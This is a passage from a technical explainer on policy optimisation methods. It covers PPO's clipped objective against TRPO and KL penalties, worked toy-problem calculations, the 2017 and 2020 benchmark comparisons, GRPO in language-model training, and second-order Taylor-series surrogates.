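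TRPO is also harder to implement and to combine with other techniques. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues call it "relatively complicated" and say that it is incompatible with networks that share parameters between the policy and the value function. Sharing parameters saves computation and lets each task benefit from what the other learns. But TRPO's Fisher matrix and KL limit cover only the policy update, so a separate value-function update would change the policy through the shared weights without being subject to the limit.

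They also list dropout as incompatible. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which makes the action probabilities random, so the probability ratio and the KL divergence show a change even when the weights are the same. But *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that naive dropout destabilises policy gradient methods in general, and that reapplying the same random pattern during the update makes training stable for PPO and for A2C, a simpler policy gradient method.

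## The case for clipping and ordinary gradient ascent: PPO

TRPO limits how far the policy moves with a KL constraint that is separate from the surrogate objective L. It needs this constraint because L keeps rising as the policy moves away from the old one, and enforcing it requires the Fisher matrix and a line search. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues argue that an algorithm can match TRPO's reliability without any of these if the objective itself stops rewarding large policy changes. A first-order optimiser can then take many steps on the same batch of data.

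Repeated gradient steps need some restraint. Ordinary policy gradient code differentiates the average of log π′(a|s) × A, which has the correct gradient at the old policy. Schulman and colleagues report that taking repeated steps to increase this average often causes "destructively large policy updates". The toy problem showed that increasing L this way is no safer.

### The clipped objective

For each sampled state and action, PPO replaces the term rA in L with

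min( rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ).

The clip function leaves r unchanged between 1−ε and 1+ε and otherwise moves it to the nearer limit. OpenAI's announcement of PPO gives 0.1 or 0.2 as the usual values of ε. The limits are relative to the old policy's probabilities. With ε = 0.2, raising an action's probability can improve the objective only until that probability reaches 60% if the old policy chose the action half the time, or 1.2% if it chose the action 1% of the time.

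Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that the expression simplifies to min(rA, A + ε|A|). Each sample's contribution has an upper bound slightly above its starting value of A, but no lower bound. Once the contribution reaches the upper bound, it is constant, so its gradient is zero.

Inside the band, every sample has the same gradient as in L. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage:

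| | Ratio above 1+ε | Ratio below 1−ε |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient vanishes | Gradient remains |
| Negative advantage | Gradient remains | Gradient vanishes |

Clipping sets a sample's gradient to zero once the policy has made an action with positive advantage more likely, or one with negative advantage less likely, by more than the clipping limit. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient remains, so the optimiser can correct the mistake. Such mistakes are common because all the samples share one network, and an update that moves most of the probabilities in the right direction can move a few in the wrong one.

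The minimum preserves these corrections. If PPO used only the clipped term, there would be no gradient to bring back a good action whose probability had fallen below the clipping range. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample gives the same gradient as clipping. This is nearly a tautology, because the coefficient is zero where clipping keeps the sample's gradient and elsewhere takes whatever value cancels it. For good actions that value is negative, whereas an ordinary KL penalty always has a positive coefficient.

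### Clipping in the toy problem

Let the old policy again have θ = 0.4, with ε = 0.2 and exact averages in place of samples. As θ rises, the ratio for action 1, θ/0.4, reaches the top of the band at θ = 0.48, and the ratio for action 0, (1−θ)/0.6, reaches the bottom at θ = 0.52. The table gives each state-action pair's contribution to the slope of the clipped objective.

| State and action | Advantage | Slope, θ from 0.4 to 0.48 | Slope, θ from 0.48 to 0.52 | Slope, θ above 0.52 |
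|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, action 1 | +0.12 | +0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Start, action 0 | −0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 0 |
| After a 1, action 1 | −0.60 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| After a 1, action 0 | +0.40 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| After a 0, action 1 | +0.60 | +0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| After a 0, action 0 | −0.40 | +0.24 | +0.24 | 0 |
| Total | | +0.40 | −0.08 | −0.40 |

The clipped objective peaks at θ = 0.48, where the true return is 0.4992, just short of the maximum of 0.5, whereas L peaks at the worst possible policy.

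All of the downward slope comes from the state after a 1. There, a higher θ makes the bad action more likely and the good one less likely, so the ratios move in the direction that lowers the objective, and clipping doesn't affect them. Clipping removes upward slope from the other samples but adds no downward slope, and the samples from the state after a 1 then outweigh what is left. If a higher θ had improved the unclipped objective for every sample, the clipped objective would have gone flat at 0.52, with no gradient to bring the policy back from any point beyond it.

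In this example, if the objective used only the clipped term instead of the minimum, it would rise until θ = 0.52 and then stay level until θ = 1, so the worst policy would tie for the best score.

The peak is so close to the optimum partly by luck, since its position depends on the old probabilities and ε, not on where the return stops rising. With ε = 0.5, the peak would be at θ = 0.6, where the return has fallen back to 0.48. Even with ε = 0.2, a second round starting from 0.48 has its peak at 0.576, and moving there would lower the return from 0.499 to 0.488. An exact maximiser of the clipped objective would thus overshoot, much as TRPO does with a fixed KL limit. PPO, however, takes a set number of gradient steps rather than maximising exactly.

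### A lower bound on the surrogate, not on the return

The clipped objective takes the minimum of rA and a clipped term, so its average over a batch can never exceed the sampled surrogate. Schulman and colleagues therefore call it a pessimistic bound. The surrogate can itself overstate the return, so the clipped objective isn't necessarily a lower bound on the policy's performance, although their introduction describes it as one.

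In the toy problem, the clipped objective can exceed the true return. With the old return added, it peaks at 0.512, where the true return is 0.4992. As θ rises from 0.4, it is below the true return only between 0.56 and 0.64. At θ = 1, the true return is zero, but the clipped objective is still 0.317.

The bounds behind TRPO subtract a penalty for the distance between the policies, to account for the change in state visits. As *ExO-PPO* (2026) describes, PPO clips the probability ratio r in the surrogate and drops the penalty. Clipping limits the distance between the policies only indirectly. The total variation between two policies in a state is half the average of |r−1| over the old policy's actions, so if every ratio stayed between 1−ε and 1+ε, the average total variation could not exceed ε/2, or 0.1 for the usual ε of 0.2. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (2021)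 uses this link to justify clipping, but warns that it is approximate and needs a small learning rate, since the first few steps can otherwise move ratios far outside that range. In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) tells students not to treat clipping as a hard trust region or a safety guarantee.

Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization*, apply clipping to a robot controller that plans by sampling sequences of future controls and simulating each one from the robot's current state. The controller then shifts its sampling distribution towards the sequences that perform better. This changes how likely each sequence is but not what happens when the robot follows it, so reweighting the old samples gives the new distribution's performance exactly. Wang et al. prove that,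 with exact averages, any update that doesn't lower the clipped objective cannot make the planner's objective worse. PPO has no such guarantee in reinforcement learning because its ratios don't correct for the change in which states the policy visits.

### Why the first step ignores the clip

At the start of each round, the new policy is the same as the old one, so every ratio is exactly 1, well inside the clipping range, and clipping affects no samples. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) states more generally that the clipped and unclipped gradients differ only for samples at or beyond the edge where clipping takes effect. The clipped objective is therefore first-order in the same sense as L, and the first step of each round is an ordinary policy gradient step.

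Clipping can only act after the policy has moved. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* points out that the size of the first step therefore depends on the steepness of the surrogate and the optimiser, not on ε. A large enough learning rate could take the policy well outside the clipping range before clipping removes any gradients.

Döring and colleagues suggest forgetting about trust regions and thinking of PPO as policy gradient ascent that reuses its data. They analyse C rounds of K steps each, with exact gradients and a sufficiently small learning rate η. The smallest squared gradient of the return that the algorithm reaches is at most

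2Δ/(ηCK) + Bη²(K−1)(2K−1),

where Δ is how far the starting policy's return is from the best possible and B is a constant that depends on the problem. A small gradient means that the policy is close to a point where no small change would help.

Extra steps per round shrink the left-hand term, because the policy makes more progress on the same data. They also increase the right-hand term, the cost of following a surrogate whose gradient is increasingly wrong. With one step per round that cost is zero. Whether reuse pays depends on the learning rate. On a simple function like −x², gradient ascent with the ideal learning rate reaches the top in one step, and any further biased steps can only do harm. But nobody knows the ideal rate for a neural network, and practitioners set it cautiously low, which leaves room for extra steps to help. (The theorem covers a close relative of PPO, which drops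 every sample outside the band, including those that PPO would keep as corrections.)

### The version with a KL penalty

Schulman and colleagues also proposed a version of PPO without clipping. It maximises the average of rA minus β times the average KL divergence from the old policy, again with many small gradient steps. This objective is close to the penalised one from TRPO's theory, but it uses the average divergence instead of the maximum, and an adjustable coefficient β instead of the very large C.

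The difficulty is choosing β. In the toy problem, with both terms averaged over time steps, β = 0.5 puts the peak at exactly θ = 0.5, the best policy. Doubling β moves the peak to 0.449, which stops short of the best policy, and halving it moves the peak to 0.593, where most of the gain is lost.

The adaptive variant therefore adjusts β after each round, based on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. If the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, it halves β. If the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, it doubles β. The new β applies to the next round, so an individual update can still miss the target by a wide margin, though Schulman and colleagues found this rare. They also found that the results were not very sensitive to the factors of 1.5 and 2, and that the initial β hardly mattered.

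When policy updates are small, the adaptive rule for β weakens the penalty. This pushes the updates back towards a constant amount of policy change, as in TRPO, even when there is little left to gain.

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, used the adaptive penalty on a large scale. They spread data collection and gradient calculation over many parallel workers and trained simulated bodies, including a 28-degree-of-freedom humanoid, to run and jump through randomly generated obstacle courses. On three simpler benchmark tasks, their version performed about as well as TRPO and took less wall-clock time. One of these tasks required the agent to remember a target after it disappeared, so the policy was a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Heess and colleagues chose PPO partly because an algorithm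 that needs only gradients is more convenient for such networks. They also added a term penalising large violations of the KL limit, so the experiment doesn't test the adaptive penalty alone.

### The full algorithm

In each round of PPO, several copies of the old policy, called actors, each run for a fixed number of steps, usually far fewer than in a whole episode. The algorithm estimates an advantage for every step, using generalised advantage estimation cut off at each actor's last step. It then shuffles the data into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each, making several passes (epochs) over the whole batch. The updated policy becomes the old policy for the next round, and the algorithm discards the data.

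TRPO takes one step per batch, while PPO reuses each batch for several gradient steps, and the number varies widely. In the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, PPO trained on each batch of 2,048 timesteps for 10 epochs with minibatches of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps. On Atari, eight actors collected 128 timesteps each, and three epochs with minibatches of 256 gave 12 gradient steps.

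If the policy and the value function share a network, their updates have to be combined. PPO does this by maximising

clipped objective − c₁ × (value error)² + c₂ × entropy,

where the value error is the gap between the network's estimate of V(s) and a target computed from the observed rewards. Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are, and the bonus discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. Schulman and colleagues set c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 0.01 on Atari. For the robots they used separate networks and no entropy bonus. With the extra terms, the first step follows the gradient of the combined objective, so only its clipped part matches the policy gradient.

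PPO handles shared networks, which are a problem for TRPO, by adding one term to its objective. Schulman and colleagues say the whole method requires changing only a few lines of ordinary policy gradient code. But the algorithm as stated leaves some details to implementers. For example, the code for OpenAI's PPO tutorial takes up to 80 policy gradient steps per batch but stops early if the average KL divergence grows too large, because clipping alone can let the policy move too far.

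### The 2017 robot experiments

To compare the objectives, Schulman and colleagues trained agents on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds per task and one million time steps per run. They scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 episodes, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result on that task scores 1. Each entry below is an average over 21 runs.

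| Objective | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
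| Fixed KL penalty | β = 10 | 0.69 |

The clearest result is that 320 unrestrained steps per batch are too many, though the average score makes the failure look more general than it was. Schulman and colleagues attribute the negative average to one task, HalfCheetah, where the agent did far worse than a random policy. If the other six tasks averaged the same as a random policy, HalfCheetah must have scored about −2.7, and if they averaged better, it must have scored even lower. The comparison also didn't include an unclipped agent that took fewer steps per batch, so it supports restraint for an algorithm that reuses its data heavily but leaves open whether clipping would help one that reuses its data less.

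The case for clipping over a KL penalty is much weaker. The best clipped setting scores 0.08 higher than the best adaptive penalty, but changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the score by 0.12, below four of the penalised settings. The published table has no error bars, and three seeds per task is very few.

The fixed penalty did nearly as well as the adaptive one, although Schulman and colleagues say that a fixed β is not sufficient to emulate TRPO's steady improvement with a first-order optimiser. The best fixed β scored within 0.02 of the best adaptive version, and scores varied only from 0.62 to 0.72 over a more than thirtyfold range of β. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) later replaced clipping with a fixed penalty in a variant of PPO that alternates policy updates with a separate auxiliary training phase, and found that the clipped and penalised versions performed "remarkably similarly".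 The paper suggests that clipping or an adaptive penalty may matter more when the rewards are badly scaled. This is a reasonable guess, and it would also explain why a single β can fail across very different problems.

Schulman and colleagues then compared PPO, with ε = 0.2, against TRPO and several other methods on the same seven tasks. PPO did best on almost all of them. They had tuned the other methods too, but they chose PPO's ε using results on these same tasks, which gives PPO some advantage. PPO also differs from TRPO in its clipped objective, its repeated epochs and the details of its code, so a comparison of the whole algorithms can't show which difference explains its better results.

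### The Atari experiments

On Atari, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C, which takes a single gradient step per batch, and ACER, a more complicated method that stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. All three used the same network architecture, and A2C and ACER used settings tuned for this benchmark. Each algorithm was trained three times on each of 49 games, for 40 million frames per run, and the comparison counted the games on which each algorithm scored highest.

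| Measure | A2C | ACER | PPO | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

PPO learned faster on most games, but ACER more often ended up with the better policy. Counting wins also leaves out the margins, some of which were very large. PPO finished with 9,929 points on Kangaroo to ACER's 50, while ACER finished with 37,802 on Gopher to PPO's 2,933. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that ACER did marginally better on Atari and argued for PPO because it is simpler.

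A2C is the more useful comparison for the argument about data reuse, since PPO is roughly A2C with extra clipped steps on each batch. In the published table of final scores, PPO beats A2C on 40 of the 49 Atari games, loses on eight and ties on one, which is good evidence that the extra steps helped. It is weaker evidence about clipping, because the Atari experiments did not include TRPO or an unclipped or KL-penalised version of PPO. In 2017, the evidence that PPO keeps TRPO's reliability therefore came from small networks and seven simulated robotics tasks.

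## Why PPO-style objectives became the default

PPO became a default before anyone had tested it widely. In July 2017, OpenAI announced that the new method was already its standard reinforcement learning algorithm "because of its ease of use and good performance". The company released code for PPO at the same time, so anyone who wanted to try reinforcement learning could start from a working program. It soon added a GPU version that ran about three times as fast on Atari.

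### Large projects at OpenAI

The most prominent early test of PPO was OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes using PPO to train the system's network of about 159 million parameters over ten months. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. A single game takes about 20,000 decisions, far more than most earlier benchmarks required.

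This is strong evidence that PPO works at very large scale, but weak evidence about whether another method would have worked better. Berner and colleagues considered Q-learning, evolutionary strategies and other policy gradient methods early on, and chose PPO because it was the first to show any progress. After that, experiments were so expensive that they set many details "for historical reasons" or after only preliminary tests. Picking the first method that works is sensible in a project like this, but it favours methods that are easy to get working over ones that need more tuning and might end up better.

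OpenAI's robotics team also used PPO. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation and then had it solve a real cube. They credit the result to a custom robot platform and a technique that keeps making the simulated environments harder and more varied, and they don't list the policy objective as a key component.

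### The 2020 comparison

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al., 2020), a Google study, compared six policy objectives in a single code base so that differences in implementation couldn't distort the results.

| Objective | Treatment of a sampled action |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Changes its log-probability in proportion to its advantage, with no correction for old data |
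| V-trace | Does the same, but weights each sample by its probability ratio, up to a cap |
| PPO | Uses the clipped objective |
| AWR | Imitates the action, with a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage, up to a cap |
| V-MPO | Resembles AWR, but uses only the better half of the batch and adjusts the weights automatically |
| Repeat positive advantages | Imitates every action with a positive advantage, all with equal weight |

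For each of five simulated robots, Andrychowicz and colleagues drew 2,000 configurations at random. Each configuration specified an objective, that objective's own settings, one of five learning rates, and 1, 3 or 10 passes over each batch. They trained three agents per configuration, or 30,000 in all, and scored each agent by its average return over the whole of training, which favors fast learning. They compared objectives by the 95th percentile of their scores, which is roughly the best score to expect from trying 20 random configurations.

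With randomly drawn settings, PPO did best on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth, HalfCheetah. Random draws put an objective that is sensitive to its settings at a disadvantage, even if good settings are easy to find, so Andrychowicz and colleagues also compared the objectives at their best settings. PPO still did best on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks, and was among the best on the other three. The plain policy gradient and V-trace did worse on all five, probably because they work poorly once the policy has moved away from the one that collected the data.

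Andrychowicz and colleagues say they did not set out to rank the objectives in general. V-trace was designed for distributed training on nearly fresh data, and AWR mainly for older data. They ran V-MPO without its usual KL constraint. They also left out TRPO and KL-penalised PPO. The comparison therefore can't show that clipping is the best way to limit policy change, though it does support limiting it when an algorithm reuses its data.

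A later comparison on language models was less favorable to PPO's clipping rule. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* tested four clipping rules inside the PPO objective on grade-school mathematics problems, and the rule it proposes beat the other three, including PPO's. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PPO's rule quickly drove the policy's entropy almost to zero, so the model almost stopped trying alternatives. The winning rule's inventors ran the test, and they used one small dataset. But the 2020 result came from small networks controlling simulated robots, and there was never much reason to assume it would carry over to language.

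### Language models and GRPO

By then PPO was well established in language-model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of one).

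*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces RLHF with PPO from experiments on text continuation and summarisation in 2019 and 2020 to its adoption as the standard way to train assistants in 2022. Much of the early work came from OpenAI, where PPO was already the default, so habit probably played a part.

PPO was expensive here because of its critic, the network that estimates V(s). *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the critic is often as large as the language model itself. In 2024 researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed it. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of G responses to the same prompt from the old policy, gives each a reward Rᵢ, and estimates the advantage of response i as

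Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the response gets this same advantage. GRPO then maximises PPO's clipped objective, with a probability ratio for each token.

The standard version also subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning began. The reference policy is separate from the old policy, which changes every round. The penalty limits how far the model drifts over all of training, while clipping acts within a single round.

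Suppose the model answers a mathematics question eight times and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing.

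Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when the spread of rewards is smaller. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this among GRPO's biases. If the model solves a question with probability p, the group is large and every token counts equally, the first gradient step follows ∇p/√(p(1−p)) instead of ∇p. A question that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has about five times the weight of one that it solves half the time. To first order, GRPO's objective matches the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over the questions rather than the average reward.

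The choice of baseline also matters more than it does for a plain policy gradient, where subtracting any function of the state does not bias the gradient. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that, with clipping, changing the baseline can change the sign of an advantage and therefore which clipping limit applies. This can move the maximum of the objective.

GRPO uses less memory than PPO, but its advantage estimates are noisier. Their random error shrinks only as 1/√G, where G is the number of responses sampled per prompt, so GRPO usually needs many more responses per prompt than PPO does. For problems with checkable answers, developers have mostly found this tradeoff worthwhile.

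### The practical reasons

PPO's convenience explains a lot of this history, though some of its advantages matter more than others.

PPO needs only an objective that standard automatic differentiation software can handle. A team that already trains networks with Adam can therefore keep most of its code, whereas TRPO needs its own solver. This brings reinforcement learning closer to supervised learning, where, as OpenAI described it in its PPO announcement, one writes down a cost function and runs gradient descent. The announcement contrasted this with reinforcement learning, which has many moving parts that are hard to debug.

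In OpenAI Five, the policy and the value estimate shared a single recurrent layer that held 84% of the parameters, so keeping two copies would have been very wasteful. Sharing saves computation but doesn't necessarily improve learning. Andrychowicz and colleagues got better results from separate networks on four of five simulated robot tasks. GRPO has no value network, so this choice doesn't arise.

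Andrychowicz and colleagues found that several passes over each batch of data were crucial for learning from a limited number of simulator steps. Language-model training often reuses each batch less. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) gives four updates per batch as typical, and examines whether the importance ratio is still worth computing with so few.

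PPO suits distributed hardware because each GPU can compute a gradient on its own share of the data, and the system then averages the results. At its peak, OpenAI Five did this on 1,536 GPUs, with nearly three million time steps in each gradient step. PPO was also convenient to run this way because software for averaging gradients already existed for supervised learning. TRPO can run in parallel too, and OpenAI's 2017 release included parallel versions of both algorithms.

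TRPO's ten Fisher-vector products add as much computation to each update as one to ten extra gradients, depending on how much of the batch they use, and Lee points out that the line search needs further evaluations of the policy. This hardly matters with a tiny network and a slow simulator, but a language model accounts for nearly all of the computation in training, so the extra work raises the total noticeably. PPO's repeated passes also take computation, but each of its gradients moves the policy, while TRPO uses all ten products for one step. TRPO's overhead makes it unattractive for large models, but the overhead is only a constant factor, so it doesn't rule TRPO out.

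### Where things stand in 2026

In language-model training, the clipped objective is still standard in published work. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe PPO's surrogate as the one that modern pipelines adopt, and they train models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with GRPO and its close relative DAPO. (Companies don't publish everything they do, so their internal recipes may differ.)

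DeepSeek has used GRPO through several generations of models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses it, and Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* explains that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned from automatically checkable answers, does too. According to jianyuh's *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), V3.2 kept GRPO but corrected a bias in its KL estimate and began excluding some stale responses from the update.

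The same objective has spread to agents that use tools. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains a research agent with GRPO, including the ratio, the clip and the KL penalty. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) trains an agent that generates videos, with different upper and lower clipping limits and no KL penalty.

The critic is the part of PPO that language-model developers have most clearly abandoned. They have kept some form of ratio and clip but keep adjusting both. DAPO, from ByteDance, raises the upper clipping limit so that the probability of unlikely tokens can increase more. GSPO reduces noise by using one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. *APPO* (2026) describes two more variants. GPPO addresses the vanishing gradients of clipped tokens, and CISPO, from the MiniMax-M1 project, clips the weight on a sample instead of cutting off its update. Other developers have returned to simpler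 REINFORCE-style updates, which a later section covers.

*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) warns that ratio-based objectives don't transfer easily to recommendation systems, because the rewards come from imperfect teacher models and the policy can choose only among tokens that identify items.

In robotics, the choice of method depends mainly on how easily new data can be collected. In 2026 course notes, Lee calls an on-policy method such as PPO "often a practical default" when a simulator can run large batches of robots in parallel on GPUs. PPO discards its data after each round, but such a simulator can quickly generate more.

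For physical robots, where data are limited, Lee points to off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3. These methods store past experience and learn action values from it, even if a much older policy collected it, so each step the robot takes can contribute to many updates. But stale data and repeated critic updates can introduce errors, and Lee concludes that neither on-policy nor off-policy methods are always better.

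### How much of the lead is self-made

Once an objective becomes the default, researchers tune it, write code for it and fix its problems, which makes it harder to beat. For example, Chen and colleagues found that training with 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, added enough noise to the probability ratios to trigger clipping nearly four times as often as usual. Clipping then removed gradients that should have suppressed garbled text, so garbled text became more common. They fixed this by recalculating the clipping limits every 20 steps, which restored normal performance. A less popular objective with the same problem might have gained a reputation for instability instead.

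The 2020 study has a similar problem. Andrychowicz and colleagues built their base configuration around PPO's usual settings because PPO was probably the most widely used on-policy algorithm. All six objectives therefore ran with network sizes, batch sizes and initial weights close to those chosen for PPO. In a separate experiment, starting the policy's last layer with smaller weights raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, so an objective that needed different settings could easily have looked worse than it was.

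Still, favourable settings are unlikely to explain PPO's whole lead. The study varied the learning rate and the number of passes for every objective. PPO's most robust wins were on Ant and Humanoid, which the original PPO paper did not include, and nobody had tuned its published settings on them. PPO's advantage over the plain policy gradient looks real, at least for agents that reuse their data, but its advantage over AWR and V-MPO is harder to judge.

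Language-model developers dropped the critic soon after GRPO offered a substitute that needed less memory and compute, so habit wasn't enough to keep it in use. They kept the ratio and the clip, but removing those would have saved far less than removing a second large network.

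## The case for adding higher-order terms to the objective

TRPO and PPO limit the error in the surrogate L by keeping the new policy close to the old one, but they do not correct the error that remains. Tang and colleagues proposed estimating the error and adding the estimate to the objective. They treat L as the start of a series whose later terms account for changes in which states the policy visits, and they argue that the next term is worth computing.

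### The series

The series comes from the exact but noisy correction that weights each old trajectory by the product of its probability ratios. Tang and colleagues write every ratio as 1 + (r − 1) and multiply out:

r₀r₁r₂… = 1 + Σₜ (rₜ − 1) + Σₜ<ᵤ (rₜ − 1)(rᵤ − 1) + …

The order of a term, K, is the number of factors (r − 1) in it. These factors always come from different time steps.

The next step is to multiply by the discounted rewards and average over the old policy's trajectories. In any state, r − 1 averages to zero over the old policy's actions, because both policies' probabilities sum to 1. Rewards that arrive before the last decision in a product therefore drop out, and subtracting V(s) at that decision changes nothing. This leaves the advantage of the last decision:

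L₁ = average of Σₜ γ^t (rₜ − 1) A(sₜ, aₜ)

L₂ = average of Σₜ<ᵤ γ^u (rₜ − 1)(rᵤ − 1) A(sᵤ, aᵤ)

J(π′) = J(π) + L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + …

TRPO and PPO use J(π) + L₁ as their surrogate, where L₁ is the first-order term. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this surrogate as a linear approximation of the return in the space of policies. The second-order term, L₂, corrects for pairs of decisions by raising or lowering the predicted gain from a later decision according to how the new policy has changed the probability of an earlier one.

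The toy problem has only one pair of decisions, so the whole calculation fits in a table. Moving θ from 0.4 to 0.5 gives action 1 a ratio of 1.25 and action 0 a ratio of 0.833.

| Decisions | Probability under the old policy | First r − 1 | Second r − 1 | Advantage of the second decision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 0.16 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.60 | −0.038 |
| 1, then 0 | 0.24 | +0.25 | −0.167 | +0.40 | −0.017 |
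| 0, then 1 | 0.24 | −0.167 | +0.25 | +0.60 | −0.025 |
| 0, then 0 | 0.36 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.40 | −0.011 |

The average product is −0.02, which cancels the surrogate's overestimate at θ = 0.5. For any θ, the second-order term is −2(θ−0.4)². Adding it to L gives 0.48 + 0.4(θ−0.4) − 2(θ−0.4)², which equals the true return 2θ(1−θ). The maximum is then at θ = 0.5, the best policy, and the optimiser can find it without a trust region.

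### How far the series can be trusted

Problems with more than two decisions have third-order terms and beyond, so stopping at K = 2 leaves an error. Tang and colleagues bound it using the L1 distance D, which adds up |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| over the actions in the state where the sum is largest. (D is twice the total variation distance.) With x = γD/(1−γ), the error after K orders is at most

x^(K+1)/(1−x) × R_max/(γ(1−γ)),

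where R_max is the largest possible reward. The bound requires x < 1, or D < (1−γ)/γ, and under that condition the infinite series converges.

Each extra order multiplies the bound on the error by x, the distance between the two policies as a fraction of the permitted distance. Adding the second-order term therefore halves the worst-case error at half the permitted distance and cuts it to a tenth at a tenth of that distance. The bound shrinks by the largest factor when the policies are close, where the first-order surrogate was already accurate.

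At γ = 0.99, the permitted distance is about 0.0101. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability reaches this limit when it raises the probability of one from 50% to about 50.5%. With ε = 0.2, PPO's clipped objective can keep increasing until the shift is about 20 times as large. So at the step sizes people use, the theorem does not guarantee that the series converges or that its second term helps.

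The series can still be accurate beyond that distance. In the toy problem, γ = 1 makes the permitted distance zero, but two terms are exact at any distance. In *Reflective Policy Optimization*, Gan, Yan and colleagues (2024) derive a version that stops after K terms and has an exact expression for the remainder. Their bound is the one above without the factor 1/(1−x). It holds at every distance, but beyond x = 1 it grows with each extra order.

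For episodes with a fixed number of decisions, the series is finite, since a term can't contain more factors than there are decisions. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) bound the error remaining after each order in terms of β, the number of decisions times D. At β = 1, the first-order error is at most 0.72 times the largest possible total reward, and the second-order error is at most 0.22 times that reward. At β = 2, both bounds are larger than any possible difference between two returns. With 100 decisions, β = 1 means D = 0.01, so finite episodes remove the convergence condition but leave the safe step size about the same.

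### Estimating the second-order term

The second-order term, L₂, can be estimated without data from the new policy. Tang and colleagues describe picking a random time step from a trajectory of the old policy, then a random later one, with longer gaps less likely because of discounting. The product of the deviations at both steps and the advantage at the later step, suitably scaled, is an unbiased estimate of L₂ if the advantages are correct.

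In their experiments they instead used every pair in a stretch of trajectory, which takes computation proportional to the square of the stretch's length. Liu and Xiong keep a running total of the earlier deviations and multiply each new deviation by it, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length.

The algorithm, TayPO-2, adds the estimates of L₁ and L₂ and follows the gradient of the sum, so it optimises a second-order objective with a first-order optimiser. Liu and Xiong prove that, at the old policy, the second-order term supplies exactly the part of the Hessian of the return that L lacks, but the algorithm never computes a Hessian.

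The main drawback of higher-order terms is noise. Suppose an episode has 100 decisions and each ratio is equally likely to be a little above or a little below 1. The table gives the variance that each order adds to the trajectory's weight, leaving out rewards.

| Ratios | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 or 1.2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 49.5 |

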